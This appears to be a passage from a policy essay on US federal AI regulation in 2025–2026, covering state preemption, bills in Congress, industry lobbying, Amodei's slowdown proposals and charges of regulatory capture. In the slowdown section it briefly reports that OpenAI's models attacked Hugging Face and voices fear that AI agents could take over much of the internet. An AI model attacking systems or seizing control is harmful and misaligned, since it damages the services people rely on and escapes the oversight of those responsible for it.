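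"Federal regulation" can mean at least three things. Binding safety duties would make developers test their models or submit to audits, and punish those that refuse. Voluntary federal testing lets a government agency examine a model if the developer agrees. Preemption alone stops states from regulating and adds no federal rule. A developer that didn't test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would break the law under binding duties, but not under voluntary testing. Under preemption alone, California couldn't punish it either. A company that wanted any of the three could honestly say that it favoured a national approach.

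### The moratorium of 2025

In a March 2025 submission on the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and in return get relief from state AI laws. In its own submission, Google asked for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier models. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

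House Republicans went further than OpenAI's proposal. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most AI laws. The bill included neither a federal safety standard nor the voluntary partnership OpenAI had described. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up some of the funds.

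The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly disagreed with the idea. OpenAI had asked for preemption, but that doesn't mean it endorsed the moratorium's text.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article on 5 June. He argued that ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology, and that the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a federal one. He proposed a federal transparency standard, which could then replace state laws on the same subject. So in 2025 Anthropic accepted preemption in principle but opposed it without a federal standard.

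On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because many senators joined once it was clear that the moratorium would lose. Still, the episode is the best evidence of what several of SB 1047's opponents would accept from the federal government. They had said in 2024 that a federal law should come instead of a state one, but in 2025, when they could have insisted on a federal law in return for a ban on state ones, they lobbied for a ban without it.

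### Two executive orders

President Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. He threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had those laws. He also asked for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

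A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the states' laws stayed in force unless a judge struck them down. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. NetChoice, whose members included Google and Meta, welcomed the order. The developers' own positions on it are harder to document than their positions on the moratorium, because the order needed no vote and they had less reason to lobby in public.

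In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement. This was close to the federal half of OpenAI's 2025 proposal.

It soon looked less voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer in that position has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Companies that had called SB 1047 vague might reasonably have preferred its release rule, which at least set a legal test and left the decision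 to a judge.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined duties for AI developers with preemption of state laws. The 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, for three years states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models," in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

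That was a much better offer than the moratorium, since it lasted three years instead of ten and replaced state duties with federal ones. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats still rejected it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July Obernolte turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The article mentions no ban on dangerous releases and no new liability, so the bill is closer to Illinois's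 SB 315 than to SB 1047.

OpenAI endorsed this bill, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI deserves credit for this, because the endorsement commits it to a particular text with binding duties, which Jason Kwon's 2024 letter never did, and makes his preference for federal rules more believable. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill, because Illinois had already made a yearly audit compulsory from 2028. The sponsors also presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which OpenAI had wanted to avoid all along.

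A Senate draft would be a harder test of the companies' support for federal rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This would be close to a federal SB 1047, and most of Kwon's objections wouldn't apply to it. No developer is known to have endorsed the draft, though this proves little while the text is still being negotiated.

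None of these proposals has become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. That month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe. This partly excuses the developers, because they can't make the speaker schedule a vote.

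### The case for one national standard

A company can have good reasons to want federal law to preempt state law. Three states now have frontier safety laws, and each can amend its own at any time, so the patchwork that was hypothetical in 2024 now exists. If ten states eventually required separate audits of the same model, the tenth audit would benefit the public much less than the first.

Besides its access to classified information, the federal government can control chip exports and negotiate with China, which no state can do. If safety eventually depends on an international agreement, one national law will be easier to align with it than a collection of state laws.

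Accepting preemption in exchange for safety rules may also be the only way to get a strong law through Congress, because many Republicans and companies care more about preemption while many safety advocates care more about the rules. Advocates who refuse any preemption might keep California's $1 million penalties but miss the chance to give the federal government power to stop a dangerous release.

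Car safety law shows that a national standard doesn't have to be weak. Since 1966, federal law has given manufacturers one set of rules by barring states from setting their own safety standards for cars where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. But under the same law, complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, so people injured by a badly designed car can often still sue.

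All of this supports replacing state rules with federal ones that are at least as good, but not the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed the state rules without replacing them. The three states' current laws also differ fairly little, because they share a template.

### Political spending

The largest political fund in this dispute is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, counting pledges. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave about $25 million of this in 2025. OpenAI didn't contribute, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave about the same amount as Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

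Leading the Future campaigns for a single national framework in place of state laws. Its first target, however, was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for the US House of Representatives. If the fund only wanted Congress to set the rules, it should have welcomed a candidate with experience writing them. Its donors could consistently answer that they want federal rules of a different kind, but that would mean they objected to the content of Bores's law as well as to its being a state law.

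By February 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into political funds it set up, mostly to influence state elections. Unlike Brockman's gifts, this is company money. Spending on state legislative races seems unlikely to bring about a federal safety law, although it could well prevent state ones.

Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group favours transparency rules for developers and controls on chip exports, and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic was therefore paying for roughly what it had argued for in public. But it was also spending heavily to elect the people who would regulate it, and voters who dislike Meta or Andreessen Horowitz doing this have reason to dislike Anthropic doing it too.

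### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws, Anthropic's earlier focus, were no longer enough. On 12 September he called on the whole industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

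He proposed three steps:

- Developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments' help.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed with the call within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

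David Sacks, who had shaped the administration's hands-off policy, told Amodei to go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier" (quoted in Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). This was a fair challenge, because Amodei's company could slow its own work the next day. But it didn't address the second step, coordination among competitors, who may break antitrust law if they agree to limit what they produce. Amodei himself had said that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

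The White House responded with another set of promises. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless it does, the accord is no more legally binding than the White House commitments of 2023.

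### The November outline

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The law would also let the government block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

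This goes well beyond SB 1047, and far beyond what Anthropic wanted in July 2024, when it argued that the state should have no say in a safety plan's contents before a catastrophe. Amodei now also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he had been willing to let a federal standard replace state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage and another in which Amodei writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. These positions would keep more protections in place, but a floor gives up most of the benefits of a uniform standard.

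As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days it proposed for the law. If a developer produced such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of that research about 12% of the time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would do so 50% to 75% of the time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise almost worthless and wants development to stop.

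The fear of falling behind is a good reason to want a law, but it does less to justify choosing 14 days over, say, 30. Anthropic did make a larger sacrifice elsewhere, when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Each of these statements is compatible with either a strict law or a very weak one.

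### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, while businesses with many small, specialised models could not. The arithmetic is sound, since a compliance bill of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million.

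Sacks had made a more specific complaint in an October post. He said that Anthropic had written a bill, then circulating in Congress, that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's and represented roughly $10 million of compute at 2024 prices, which a start-up can raise. If Sacks described the draft correctly and it had no cost or revenue threshold, he was right to object.

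But Congress could easily fix this by adding a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. Sacks acknowledged that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". So his objection is a reason to change the threshold, and his case would be stronger if he said which duties he would then accept.

A subtler version of the charge is that a company in the lead might well like a rule that keeps its competitors where they are. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But the details of the speed limit count against this reading. In the version Anthropic adopted for itself, the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back whoever is ahead and lets the others catch up. A government that could block training could also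 block Anthropic's, and the Commerce Department had already made the company withdraw two models.

The companies that asked for federal rules may have been both self-interested and sincere. Congress would do better to ask whether the rules would reduce the danger at a reasonable cost, which doesn't depend on who proposed them.

### Who has endorsed a binding text?

The table counts only public support for a specific federal bill that would impose safety duties on frontier developers.

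| Developer | Position on state preemption in 2025 | Binding federal safety bill endorsed | Other requests or promises in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wanted it, with voluntary federal testing | FRONTIER Act | Shared limits on superintelligence |
| Anthropic | Opposed the moratorium; open to preemption by a federal standard | None known | Five principles for a law |
| Google | Wanted it; reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | None known | Backed the September call and a global pact |
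| Meta | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | None known | Signed the White House accord |
| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | None known | Said regulation was necessary |
| xAI | None known | None known | Musk backed the September call; signed the accord |

Anthropic's blank is the most surprising. Amodei did name bills he wanted Congress to pass, but the three Mowshowitz lists, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all concern exports of chips or of the machines that make them. They would restrict other companies' sales, and Anthropic would gain if they slowed its Chinese competitors. Amodei called his plan for the duties that would bind Anthropic itself "an early outline". If the company has already drafted a bill, as Sacks says, it could publish the text for people to judge.

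Even a popular bill would be hard to pass. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the Congress elected in November is inclined toward strict rules, but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light ones. A company therefore risks less by asking for strict legislation now, since it is unlikely to get it soon, and support for a bill that could actually pass is better evidence of what a company wants.
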